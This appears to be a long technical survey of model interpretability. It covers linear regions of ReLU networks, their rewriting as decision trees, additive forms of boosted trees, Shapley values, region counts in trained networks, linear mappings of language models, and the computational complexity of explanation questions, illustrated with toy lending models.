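Six units have 64 combinations of on and off, but most never occur. For example, when a is on and b is off, unit c always switches on before e, so no such input turns on e without c. In four of the 22 regions, the whole second layer is off and the output is zero. These four adjoin one another, so merging neighbouring regions with the same formula would reduce the count to 19.

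### How the number of regions grows with depth

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved an upper limit on the number of regions. For a network with L hidden layers of n₁, n₂, …, n_L units, it is:

sum of C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The sum covers every combination of whole numbers j₁ to j_L in which no j exceeds the number of inputs, the number of units in its own layer, or n − j for any earlier layer. In the six-unit network, j₁ is the number of first-layer units that are off. The sum adds 1 × 11 regions when none are off, 2 × 5 when one is off, and 1 × 1 when both are off. The limit is 22, and the network reaches it. An older limit that counted every on-off combination gives 64, and one that multiplied the maximum for each layer gives 44.

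The bound from Serra and colleagues is lower than the older ones because it accounts for lost information. A layer with few active units passes on few independent signals, so later layers can cut in fewer directions. For two inputs and two layers of three units, Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, multiply 7 by 7 to get a theoretical maximum of 49. The bound from Serra and colleagues is 40.

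For lower limits, the main early result comes from *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), which proved that deep networks can have at least a certain number of regions if someone picks the weights well. With two inputs and eight units in each layer, the limits work out as follows:

| Hidden layers of 8 units | Most regions possible: at least | Most regions possible: at most | Same units in a single layer: at most |
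|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 2 | 592 | 1,369 | 137 |
| 3 | 9,472 | 50,653 | 301 |

Each extra layer multiplies the lower limit by 16, so the possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth. However, Serra and colleagues proved that a single layer can make more regions than a deep network with the same number of units whenever there are at least as many inputs as units. With four inputs, for example, four units in one layer can make 16 regions, while two layers of two can make at most 11.

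All these limits concern the best or worst choice of weights. According to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Hanin and Rolnick instead bounded the average number of regions over a range of weights. Neither kind of limit gives the number of regions in a particular trained network, so someone has to count them.

### Networks as decision trees

The same regions can be arranged as a tree. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, treats each unit's on-off condition as a yes-or-no question. For the six-unit network, the first question would be whether x₂ is greater than x₁ and the second whether x₁ + x₂ is positive. Up to four more would follow about units c to f, with wording that depends on the earlier answers. Each final group contains a linear formula, and the tree's predictions match the network's exactly. In the abstract of the paper's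 first version, Aytekin concluded that neural networks are "indeed interpretable by design" and that the idea of a black box was obsolete.

Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, formally proved that ReLU networks can be rewritten as decision trees. They describe these trees as "white-box" models that would let people fully comprehend the network's overall behaviour, but acknowledge that finding and storing all the groups into which a tree sorts inputs is a challenge.

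Each unit can double the number of groups, so a layer of 64 units can produce 2⁶⁴ groups, or about 18 quintillion. Aytekin calls this intractable in the final version of the paper. Each question also involves a weighted sum of features, which is harder to check than one of the loan tree's cut-offs.

Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, present the same arithmetic as an advantage. They study networks, derived from ReLU networks, whose output is constant within each region, and show that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ final groups. The network is compact because the groups share parameters. With 30 units, the tree can have more than a billion groups, too many for anyone to read.

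### Which parts of a transformer break the proof

Villani and McBurney extended the theorem from simple layered networks to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, and to networks that work on graphs. The theorem doesn't cover three common parts of a transformer, but it does cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and feed-forward layers that use ReLU units.

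The best known is softmax attention, which uses exponentials to turn scores into positive weights that add up to one. With two positions in the text, each gets 50% of the weight if their scores are equal. The higher-scoring one gets 73% if it leads by 1 and 88% if it leads by 2. Its weight never reaches 100%, and a graph of that weight against the lead has no straight segment. Su and Liu point out that softmax attention is generally not linear on any open set of inputs, however small.

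Lai, Lim and Liu (2024) show in *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* that an attention layer with ReLU in place of softmax is made of cubic pieces, not linear ones. The layer multiplies queries by keys to get scores, applies ReLU to turn the scores into weights, and multiplies the weights by values. Queries, keys and values are each linear in the input, so multiplying all three gives a cubic. For example, if the input is a single number x, the query is 2x, and the key and value are both x, the output is x × max(0, 2x²), or 2x³. Stacking layers multiplies the degrees, so an encoder with t layers can have pieces of degree 3ᵗ, which is 531,441 for 12 layers.

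Normalisation is another obstacle. Layer normalisation rescales the internal numbers at each position by their spread, which involves a square root and changes with the input. Su and Liu therefore leave it out of their exact model, and Lai and colleagues say it does not fit theirs. Aytekin's proof allows for normalisation, but this works only if the averages and spreads stay fixed after training, because normalisation is linear only when it divides by a fixed number.

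Many language models also use smooth curves instead of ReLU in their feed-forward layers. A smooth curve can't be divided into a finite number of straight pieces, so Aytekin's construction would need an infinitely wide tree to reproduce even one unit that uses it.

Su and Liu can still count regions for a simplified transformer without normalisation, in which each attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel) selects only the highest-scoring position. With the rest of the text held fixed, the maximum number of regions grows as the length of the text raised to an exponent equal to the number of layers times the number of heads. This holds as long as there are fewer heads than dimensions in the internal vectors. With 8 heads and 12 layers, the exponent is 96.

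They also prove that ordinary softmax comes close to this hard selection when one position's score is far above the rest. In a text with 1,000 positions, if the top score leads by 10, the other positions together get at most about 4.5% of the weight. With a lead of 5, the calculated limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Language models may still be nearly linear around a particular text, but researchers have to measure whether they are.

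### Boosted trees as additive models

*Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) proves that boosted trees can be rewritten as an additive model by splitting every tree into its final groups. Each group adds a fixed amount to the prediction for borrowers who meet its conditions, such as a score below 680 and an LTV above 80. Adding up all the groups that test only the score gives a function of the score, and the same can be done for LTV. The groups that test both features add up to a term for the pair. A path with d questions can test at most d features, so trees of depth d give an additive model whose interaction order is at most d.

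At this stage, the same model can still be written in several ways, because one can move part of a single-feature effect into a pair term without changing any prediction. Yang and colleagues settle this with a step called purification. They subtract the average of each row and column from the pair's table, add those averages to the single-feature effects, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The toy loan tree makes a small example:

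| | LTV of 80 or less | LTV above 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 680 or more | 5% | 5% |
| Score below 680 | 11% | 20% |

If all four cells count equally, the average risk is 10.25%. A low score adds 5.25 percentage points and a high one subtracts 5.25. A high LTV adds 2.25 and a low one subtracts 2.25. The pair term adds 2.25 when either the score or the LTV is high and the other is low, and subtracts 2.25 otherwise. A borrower with a low score and a high LTV gets 10.25 + 5.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 20%, as in the tree.

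The effects depend on the cell weights. If 80% of borrowers have high scores and LTV is evenly split in both groups, the LTV effect falls from 2.25 to 0.9, although the tree is the same. Yang and colleagues describe a version that takes its weights from the data. The additive form can also be harder to read. The tree shows directly that LTV makes no difference to borrowers with high scores, but in the additive form the reader has to notice that two terms cancel.

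For a large ensemble, though, the rewriting saves a lot of work. With seven features and trees of depth two, there are at most seven curves and 21 heat maps, whether the model has 50 trees or 3,000. On simulated credit applications, Yang and colleagues pruned a model of this kind to 22 effects. The chance that it ranked a random approved application above a random rejected one fell only from about 75.4% to 75.3%.

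Limiting the interaction order rules out fewer effects as the limit rises. With 20 features, there are 210 possible effects at order two, 1,350 at order three and 1,048,575 with no limit. Yang and colleagues stopped at depth three because purifying interactions of four or more features is difficult and sometimes impossible. On hourly bike rentals, the prediction error was 0.662 at depth one, 0.413 at depth two and 0.395 at depth five, so most of the improvement came from allowing interactions between pairs of features.

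### Shapley values and additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, connect additive models to Shapley values, a post-hoc method. They show that a feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In the loan tree, with equal weights, a borrower with a high score and a high LTV gets a Shapley value for LTV of 2.25 − 1.125, or 1.125 points. Yet LTV makes no difference to that borrower's risk as long as the score stays high. Readers can't tell from the Shapley value whether LTV acts alone or together with the score.

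Bordt and von Luxburg therefore define n-Shapley values, which assign a separate amount to each group of up to n features. If a model is a sum of terms that each involve at most n features, these values recover its curves and interaction terms exactly, provided that the method varies features independently. Ordinary SHAP is enough for a model without interactions. A post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful if the model's structure is simple enough.

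Villani and McBurney used the local linear models of a ReLU network to compute Shapley values quickly, by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average. This works only if the input stays in the same linear region when some of its features are replaced by reference values. *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023) also claims to compute exact Shapley values almost instantly.

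Otherwise, the shortcut can fail, as it does for the six-unit network. For the input (0.2, 0.8) and the reference point (0.8, 0.2), it gives 0 for x₁ and 1.768 for x₂, but the two outputs differ by only 0.696. The full calculation also runs the network on (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), and gives −0.239 and 0.935, which add up to 0.696. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives a related example of a ReLU network whose Shapley values follow a curve even though the network is piecewise linear.

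### Whether equality makes a model interpretable

*Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* claims that the decomposition into linear models has made black-box networks "more interpretable". That conclusion follows from the theorem only if we assume that people can understand two models equally well whenever they compute the same function.

This assumption is too broad. Suppose a lender lists the predicted risk for every credit score from 300 to 850 and every whole-number LTV from 1 to 100. The table has 55,100 rows, and anyone can read any of them. Every model that uses only these two features equals some such table, so if equality were enough to make a model interpretable, no such model could be opaque.

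Additive models raise the same problem. Bordt and von Luxburg note that any function of n features is additive once interactions of order n are allowed. The whole model can then be a single term, so calling it additive is uninformative. In one of their examples, a checkerboard pattern, the output depends on all the features jointly and every single-feature curve is flat. With seven features, they could detect the interaction but could not estimate it precisely with a reasonable number of samples.

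Lai and colleagues hope to explain transformers through splines, functions made of polynomial pieces, which mathematicians have studied since the 1940s. Knowing that a model belongs to this family helps them prove theorems about the family, but it isn't enough to understand what a particular spline with pieces of degree 531,441 does.

Equality preserves a model's outputs but not the size of its description, and size is much of what makes a model hard to understand:

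| Model | Original description | Equivalent description |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 boosted trees of depth two, seven features | Up to 12,000 final groups | At most 28 plots |
| Six-unit network | 23 weights and constants | 22 formulas with 66 numbers, plus the boundaries |
| Three layers of eight units, two inputs | 177 weights and constants | 9,472 formulas or more, in the worst case |

The rewriting makes the boosted trees much shorter but the networks longer, so it is a good reason to reclassify shallow boosted trees with few features but a much weaker one to reclassify deep networks as a whole.

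The theorem does support the narrower claim that a network is exactly interpretable locally, within a region that may be very small. A loan officer who asks about one borrower needs only one formula, which takes a few matrix multiplications to compute. The formula has no approximation error, so it avoids Rudin's objection that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. But the officer also needs to know where the formula stops applying, and in a network with 100 units that can take up to 100 inequalities.

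A long equivalent description does not prove that a model is opaque, either. Bordt and von Luxburg found that k-nearest neighbours had a very high degree of interaction, so its additive form is long and complicated. But they consider it interpretable, because people can explain the procedure and show the past cases behind a prediction. A network with thousands of regions might also have a short description that nobody has found yet. And the length of a model's description does not always indicate how hard it is to answer a question about the model.

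## Measurements on trained networks: how many linear pieces, and how usable they are

When researchers count the linear formulas in trained ReLU networks, the totals range from a dozen to nearly one for every row of data.

### Regions that contain data

Sudjianto and colleagues counted regions by running every training case through the network and grouping the cases that shared an activation pattern, then calculated the local linear model for each group. They did this for networks trained on a simulated wave, two simulated rings of points, Boston house prices, and credit data released by FICO. The house-price network had two layers of 20 units, and the others had four layers of 40. In the table, a dash means that the paper gives no figure.

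| Data | Features | Training cases | Regions with data | Cases per region | Regions with one case or one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 1 | 1,600 | 64 | 25 | — |
| Rings | 2 | 1,600 | 530 | 3.0 | 84.9% |
| House prices | 13 | About 400 | 155 | 2.6 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit | 35 | About 7,900 | 7,423 | 1.1 | 98.2% |

The FICO network has almost as many formulas as training cases. In 98.2% of its regions, there is only one case or all the cases have the same outcome, which leaves only about 130 regions with mixed outcomes. The formula in a one-case region still describes the network exactly, but nobody can check it against the data there. If the only borrower in a region repaid, that is no evidence that risk rises with each late payment at the rate in the formula. Sudjianto and colleagues see such regions as a sign of overfitting and say their local interpretation applies only to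 larger ones.

They also tested whether a formula from one region works elsewhere, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other. Guessing scores 0.5. In the rings data, the formula for the largest region had an AUC of 0.74 on its own 62 cases and 0.50 on the whole training set, so a person who has learned that formula knows nothing useful about the other 529. In the FICO data, by contrast, the formulas for several of the largest regions ranked the whole training set better than their own cases, because their coefficients were similar. The number of regions can therefore make a network look more complicated than it is.

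### Why there are not even more

Networks of this size could have far more regions, and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) explains why they usually don't. Suppose we gradually raise a borrower's credit score and watch one unit. Each time the unit switches on or off, the borrower enters a new region. For a network to have an enormous number of regions, many units would have to switch repeatedly along such a path. The sum entering each of those units would have to swing widely, or swing narrowly around the value at which the unit switches. Random starting weights rarely produce such swings, and weights that would produce them seem hard to find by training.

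Hanin and Rolnick proved that, if the weights are reasonably well behaved, the average number of regions in a given volume has an upper limit set mainly by the numbers of units and inputs. For the whole input space, a less formal argument gives roughly:

regions = (units)^(inputs) / (inputs)!

The exclamation mark means multiplying together all whole numbers up to the number of inputs. The formula does not include depth. For a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, the formula gives 96² / 2, or 4,608. Weights chosen using the construction behind the earlier lower limits would give the same network more than 34 million regions.

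The region counts of Hanin and Rolnick's trained networks stayed close to the formula. The count rose only by a small factor even when they had networks memorise random labels for random points, a task in which extra regions should help.

However, they counted regions only along lines and across two-dimensional slices of the input space. The formula's value grows very fast with the number of inputs. For the FICO network, with 160 units and 35 features, it is about 10³⁷. The 7,423 regions are only those the training data reached. Nearly every case landed in a new region, so more cases would almost certainly have revealed more regions.

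### New cases and small changes

A catalogue made from training data helps only if new cases fall into the same regions. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, tested this on five datasets. Their method computes the exact formula for each case without listing all the regions. They used much smaller networks, with 8 units in one layer, 12 in two layers or 28 in three.

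| Data | Regions, 8 units | Regions, 12 units | Regions, 28 units | Test regions without training data, 28 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 12 | 17 | 35 | 2 of 11 |
| Wheat seeds | 26 | 33 | 52 | 8 of 25 |
| Phone motion sensors | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 86 of 722 |
| Diabetes survey | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 77 of 1,035 |
| Spam emails | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 235 of 507 |

In the largest spam network, 46% of the regions that test emails reached contained no training emails. If a bank's network behaved like this, its staff could review every formula in the catalogue and the network could still score many new applications with formulas nobody had reviewed. The software can compute a missing formula when a case arrives, so each decision still has an exact local explanation, but nobody can approve the full list in advance. Sudjianto and colleagues' map of the rings data also has large areas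 without training cases. They call these areas "uncharted domain" and extract no formulas for them.

The counts in the table rise with depth, but the deeper networks also had more units. The comparison can't separate the two effects, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Hanin and Rolnick. The data also matter. The diabetes survey had about 200,000 training cases, or roughly 140 per region even in the largest network.

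Within a region, the local linear model gives exact answers to what-if questions. Barua and colleagues estimated how much an iris flower's measurements, scaled to a standard deviation of one, can change before the flower leaves its region. In the three-layer network, 90% of the test flowers stayed in their regions after a change of 0.012, half after a change of 0.109, and 6.7% after a change of 0.5. These figures are rough because, for units after the first layer, the paper's formula measures distance in the previous layer's outputs rather than in the flower's measurements.

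An exact formula has the advantage of giving the same explanation every time. Barua and colleagues' method has no random step, so it ranked the features of a spam email in the same order in all 50 runs with different random seeds. The rankings from LIME had an average correlation of only 0.09 between runs, and those from SHAP 0.51. The test shows a weakness in LIME and SHAP, but it doesn't show whether similar emails get similar explanations, or whether a retrained network would give the same ones.

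For images of handwritten digits, networks that worked from raw pixels had nearly one region per image. When Barua and colleagues used convolutional layers to turn each image into 128 learned features first, the number of regions fell to between 3,227 and 6,623. But the formulas then apply to those features, which are harder to understand than pixels.

### Merging regions

Because many regions are tiny and many formulas are alike, Sudjianto and colleagues merge regions. They find the average case in each region and link the region to its nearest neighbours. A clustering procedure then joins linked regions with similar coefficients and constants until a chosen number of clusters remains, typically between one and 20. Clusters with too few cases, for example under 30, join the nearest large one. They then fit a new linear or logistic regression to the cases in each cluster. If there are many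 features, they add a penalty that keeps the coefficients small.

They repeated the whole procedure 100 times for each dataset. The table shows average results on test data. Lower error and higher AUC are better.

| Data | Clusters | Measure | Original network | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 10.3 | Error | 0.0486 | 0.0721 |
| Rings | 9.4 | AUC | 0.9174 | 0.8720 |
| House prices | 4.0 | Error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 |
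| FICO credit | 1.6 | AUC | 0.8002 | 0.8050 |

Merging made predictions worse on three of the four datasets, and raised the error on the wave by almost half. On the fourth, FICO, the result improved slightly, by about half the standard deviation between runs.

In the FICO run that the paper shows in detail, all the regions merged into one, leaving a single logistic regression. Sudjianto and colleagues concluded that a deep network was more complicated than these data required. This is useful for a lender to know, but it is weak evidence that deep networks are interpretable, because people end up reading a logistic regression, which they already called interpretable.

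### Home lending

The same paper applies the method to home loans. The data came from a million records with 55 features, of which about 1% were defaults, and Sudjianto and colleagues drew a sample with equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults. The network had only two layers of five units. Its training data fell into 62 regions, 14 of which had a single case or a single class. Merging reduced them to three groups:

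| Group | Training cases | Share that defaulted | Most important features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 5,602 | 46% | Credit score and loan-to-value ratio |
| Low credit quality | 747 | 90% | Whether the borrower is already behind on payments |
| High credit quality | 219 | 15% | Whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis |

These groups make sense to anyone who knows the business, and according to the paper's comparison table, test AUC rose from 0.8316 to 0.8388. (Elsewhere the text puts the original network at 0.8429, which would turn the gain into a small loss.)

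Even three groups may be unnecessary, because one logistic regression might have ranked these borrowers just as well. When Sudjianto and colleagues applied the largest group's formula to the whole training set, the AUC was 0.854, compared with 0.853 when they applied each of the three formulas to its own group.

Sudjianto and Zhang presented the case again in 2021, describing a sample of 16,000 mortgages and a somewhat different list of features. But the region sizes and AUC figures are identical to those in the 2020 paper, so the 2021 paper is not an independent replication.

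### What merging gives up

Merging replaces the network's own formulas with new regressions, which no longer match the network exactly. That exact match was why Sudjianto and colleagues called ReLU networks intrinsically interpretable. If a lender keeps using the network and explains its decisions with the merged formulas, the explanation is a post-hoc approximation, and Rudin's objection applies. If the lender makes decisions with the merged model instead, the formulas are exact again, but they describe a different model, which the deep network was used to build.

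The home-lending model still needs the original network to assign borrowers to groups. The software records which of the ten units are on and looks up the group in a table. A loan officer can read all three formulas without learning why a borrower belongs to a particular group.

As an alternative, Sudjianto and colleagues offer a smaller network with one unit for each merged group. After further training, the three-unit version had a test AUC of 0.8368 on the home loans. However, several units can be on at once, so a borrower is no longer scored by just one of the three formulas.

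A designer can aim for fewer regions during training without losing exactness. Sudjianto and Zhang penalised nonzero weights in a network for the rings data and got just over ten non-trivial formulas. But Barua and colleagues found that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, sometimes produced more regions than no penalty.

### One prediction of a language model

Most language models are not piecewise linear, so they have no linear regions to count. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) nevertheless shows how to write a single prediction as a linear formula. Each operation in these models multiplies a signal by a factor that depends on the input. Golden runs the model on one text, records these factors, such as the attention weights, and then treats them as constants.

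Swish, an activation curve in some of these models, shows how this works. In its simplest form it multiplies x by 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 2 the multiplier is 0.881, so the output is 1.76. Freezing the multiplier gives the formula 0.881 × x:

| x | Swish | Formula frozen at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.64 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 |

The formula is exact at x = 2 and wrong elsewhere. It gives the wrong effect even for a tiny change in x, because the curve's slope near x = 2 is 1.09, not 0.881. The local linear model of a ReLU network correctly gives both the output and the effect of a small change.

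Combining all the frozen steps gives one matrix per token (a piece of text). Golden multiplies each matrix by its token's vector and sums the results to recover the model's output vector. In double precision, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³ for models with up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ at lower precisions and included a compressed model with 70 billion parameters.

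Even such a small error on one output can't show that a matrix explains the model. Infinitely many matrices turn any given nonzero input vector into any chosen output, just as 2 can always be multiplied by some number to get 1.76. Golden's matrices are still more plausible explanations than arbitrary ones, because they come from the model's own weights and attention.

The matrices also contain some recognisable information. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden split them into their strongest directions and translated these into words. The few dominant directions matched words such as "bridge", "Marin" and "most", the last of which was Llama 3.2 3B's prediction for the next word. Other directions had no clear connection with the text, and those from early layers were unintelligible.

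In a pilot test, Golden took the matrices for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer and mixed their effect into the processing of other texts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrices capture something about the concept, although the paper shows only three such examples.

The matrices are too large to read directly. In Llama 3.2 3B, each has 3,072 rows and columns, so a text of eight tokens produces about 75 million coefficients. They take around ten seconds to calculate and apply only to that text, so Golden has to calculate a new set even if the model adds only one word. Golden writes that the matrices become extremely different for nearby inputs, and calls the models "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear. With a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, a loan officer can reuse one formula for every borrower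 in the same region.

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) gives up exactness to predict the effects of changes. Its linear model has only 32 dimensions and works within a given context. On tasks such as recognising toxicity and irony, it closely reproduced how much GPT-2-large's output shifted when the researchers added signals at each layer. For someone who wants to know what would happen if part of the model changed, this approximation is more useful than an exact formula for one text.

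## Complexity theory: how hard it is to answer a question about a model

An exact formula for a model is useful only if someone can get answers from it, and some questions could take even a fast computer longer than anyone can wait. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing classes of models by how much computation it takes to answer a given question about a prediction, such as what change to the input would reverse it. The class that needs less computation counts as more interpretable for that question. The comparison then depends on a theorem instead of someone's judgement of what is readable.

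### Three questions about one loan

Suppose the lender now approves or rejects loans using three yes-or-no features: whether the borrower's payments are up to date, whether the credit score is 680 or more, and whether the LTV is 80 or less. A decision tree rejects anyone who is behind on payments. It approves everyone else with a high score, and approves those with a low score only if their LTV is low. One applicant is up to date, with a low score and a low LTV, so the tree approves the loan.

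The first question is how few features would have to change to reverse the decision. The answer here is one, because either a missed payment or a high LTV would be enough for the tree to reject this applicant.

Another question is which features are enough to guarantee the decision. Barceló and colleagues call such a set a sufficient reason and look for the smallest one. For this applicant, the smallest one consists of up-to-date payments and a low LTV. The tree approves any loan with both, whatever the score, but neither is enough alone.

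We can also fix some features and count how many combinations of the others lead to approval. If we fix only the up-to-date payments, the tree approves three of the four combinations of score and LTV.

With three features, there are only eight possible applicants, and a computer can try them all. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰, so it needs a shortcut. Complexity theory sorts problems by whether a shortcut exists:

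- A problem is in P if some method always solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the power is two, doubling the size quadruples the time.
- NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check. Anyone can check that three given changes reverse a decision, but finding them may take a huge search. If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no method solves these problems in the time that P allows.
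- coNP-complete problems are the mirror image. It is easy to check a counterexample, such as an applicant who shares the fixed features but gets a different decision.
- #P-complete problems ask for the number of solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.
- Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems would probably remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP-complete problem in one step.

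### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues compared three classes of models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Free binary decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that their branches can rejoin. Perceptrons are linear formulas with a cut-off. The multilayer perceptrons they studied are ReLU networks with a cut-off at the end.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
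|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is a given set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions that get a yes | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Questions about networks are never easier to answer than the same questions about the other two kinds of model, and they are usually harder. This is because a ReLU network can compute any logical formula. For example, when x and y are each 0 or 1, the unit max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y". Questions about networks are therefore at least as hard as the same questions about logical formulas, and researchers already knew that many of those were hard.

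One question is easier to answer for trees, and another for linear models. Written as a linear formula, the toy lending policy gives two points for up-to-date payments, one for a high score and one for a low LTV, and approves applicants with at least three points. To find the smallest sufficient set, the computer ranks the features by how much they helped this applicant. Up-to-date payments guarantee two points, which is not enough. Adding the next feature, the low LTV, guarantees the three points needed for approval, so the search stops. Sorting is fast even with thousands of features. In a tree, a feature's importance depends on the answers to other questions, so no such ranking works in general. The computer can quickly check any one set, but there may be an enormous number of sets to check.

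Counting the approved applicants is easier with a tree than with a linear formula because each applicant ends up in exactly one of the tree's final groups. One of the toy tree's approving groups covers two of the eight possible applicants and the other covers one, so the total is three. With a linear formula, the computer has to count the combinations of weights that reach the cut-off, which is like counting the ways to pack a knapsack.

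That counting problem also becomes manageable if the weights are small whole numbers, as in Rudin's scoring systems. With 100 features worth at most 10 points each, no total exceeds 1,000, so a computer can keep a table of how many combinations give each total and update it one feature at a time. Barceló and colleagues also proved that a computer can quickly approximate the count for any perceptron but, under standard assumptions, not for networks.

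So the three classes have no single ranking. Whether linear models are more interpretable than trees depends on the question asked about them.

### Shallow and deep networks

These categories can't distinguish shallow from deep networks, because all four questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore turned to parameterized complexity, the study of how a problem's difficulty depends on one part of it, expressed as a number k that is assumed to be small. Some problems take 2ᵏ steps for each unit of input size, which is manageable for large inputs as long as k is small. For other problems, k seems to end up in the exponent of the input size, which is much worse.

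On this finer scale, they proved that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6. In general, the problem is easier for networks with 3t + 3 layers than for networks with 9t + 27, for any positive whole number t. The proof applies to networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, and it assumes that the complexity classes in a certain series are all different.

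This supports the common belief that deeper networks are harder to interpret, but only for one question and for large differences in depth. It doesn't establish whether a 12-layer network is harder to interpret than a 6-layer one.

### One applicant or every applicant

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) asked the same kinds of questions about a model's behaviour over all inputs. A set of features is globally sufficient if their values determine the decision for every applicant. In the toy policy, only the full set of three features is globally sufficient.

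| Question | Scope | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | One input | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| | All inputs | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is a given set sufficient? | One input | P | P | coNP-complete |
| | All inputs | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

For decision trees and neural networks, the smallest set of features that is enough to determine the model's decision is easier to find for all inputs at once than for a single input. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 criteria. For an applicant who meets all 20, any 10 are enough, so there are 184,756 sets from which nothing can be removed. Bassan and colleagues proved that there is only one such set when it has to be enough for every possible input. A computer can therefore find it by starting with all the features and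 removing each one that isn't needed, in any order.

With linear models, by contrast, it can be hard to tell whether a feature ever changes a decision. Suppose a formula gives four points for up-to-date payments, two for a high score, two for a low LTV and one for being an existing customer, with approval at six. The first three features always add up to an even number, so they never leave an applicant exactly one point short. Being an existing customer therefore never changes a decision, even though its coefficient isn't zero. This is easy to check with four features. With 100 uneven weights, a computer has to establish that no combination of the other features falls just short of the cut-off, and that problem is coNP-complete.

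Sudjianto and Zhang gave linear models the top global rating and trees a lower one. But on the global questions in the table, a linear model with a cut-off is in the same complexity class as a deep network. Both results can be right because they concern different outputs. Each coefficient describes exactly how a feature affects every applicant's points total, but not whether the feature ever affects the yes-or-no decision.

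### Combining trees, or combining linear models

Breiman gave random forests a failing grade for interpretability because nobody could trace a vote among 100 trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, examined whether the difficulty comes from the size of the trees or from their number. They found that all the questions they studied remain hard when there are many trees, even if every tree stays below some fixed size.

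Most of the questions are easier to answer when the model has few trees, because the computer can go through every combination of final groups, one from each tree. Three trees with 100 final groups each have a million combinations, which is easy to check, but a hundred trees with four final groups each have about 10⁶⁰. The exception is the question about the smallest sufficient set, which is NP-complete even for a single tree.

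Combining just two linear models can make a question hard to answer. Suppose one model approves applicants with at least 50 points, the other approves those with at most 50, and the lender requires both approvals. Only applicants with exactly 50 points then get the loan. Although each model is simple on its own, deciding whether any combination of weights adds up to an exact total is NP-complete.

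Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. Deep trees are better for a computer that has to find the smallest change. Yang and colleagues did the opposite and kept trees shallow, so that people could see the effect of each feature by reading thousands of trees as a few dozen plots.

### Additive models and interactions

Each feature in an additive model has its own curve. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) showed in *Additive Models Explained* that the difficulty of answering a question about such a model still depends on the kind of curve, the values a feature can take, and the question.

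To find a smallest sufficient set, a computer must find the highest and lowest points of each curve, which show how far that feature could move the total. If each feature can take only a few listed values, the computer can try them all. If the features are continuous and the curves are splines, it can calculate the extremes with a formula. But if each curve is a neural network, finding the extremes is hard. A lender could avoid this problem by sorting credit scores into a few bands, as many tools for additive models already do, but the model would then ignore differences within a band.

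The difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on which output they explain. With splines, the problem is in P if the model outputs a number, such as the risk of default. It becomes #P-complete if the model outputs a yes or no, because the cut-off makes the effect of each feature depend on the others. Shapley values for a borrower's rejection can therefore be harder to compute than those for the estimated risk, even though both outputs come from the same curves.

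Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, studied how interactions affect the difficulty of explaining neural additive models. Without interactions, the number of calls to a network verifier needed to find the smallest sufficient set of features grows only in proportion to the model's size. A network verifier is a program that proves whether a network's output can change within given limits. Once the model can combine some fixed number of features in one term, the problem is as hard as for an unrestricted network.

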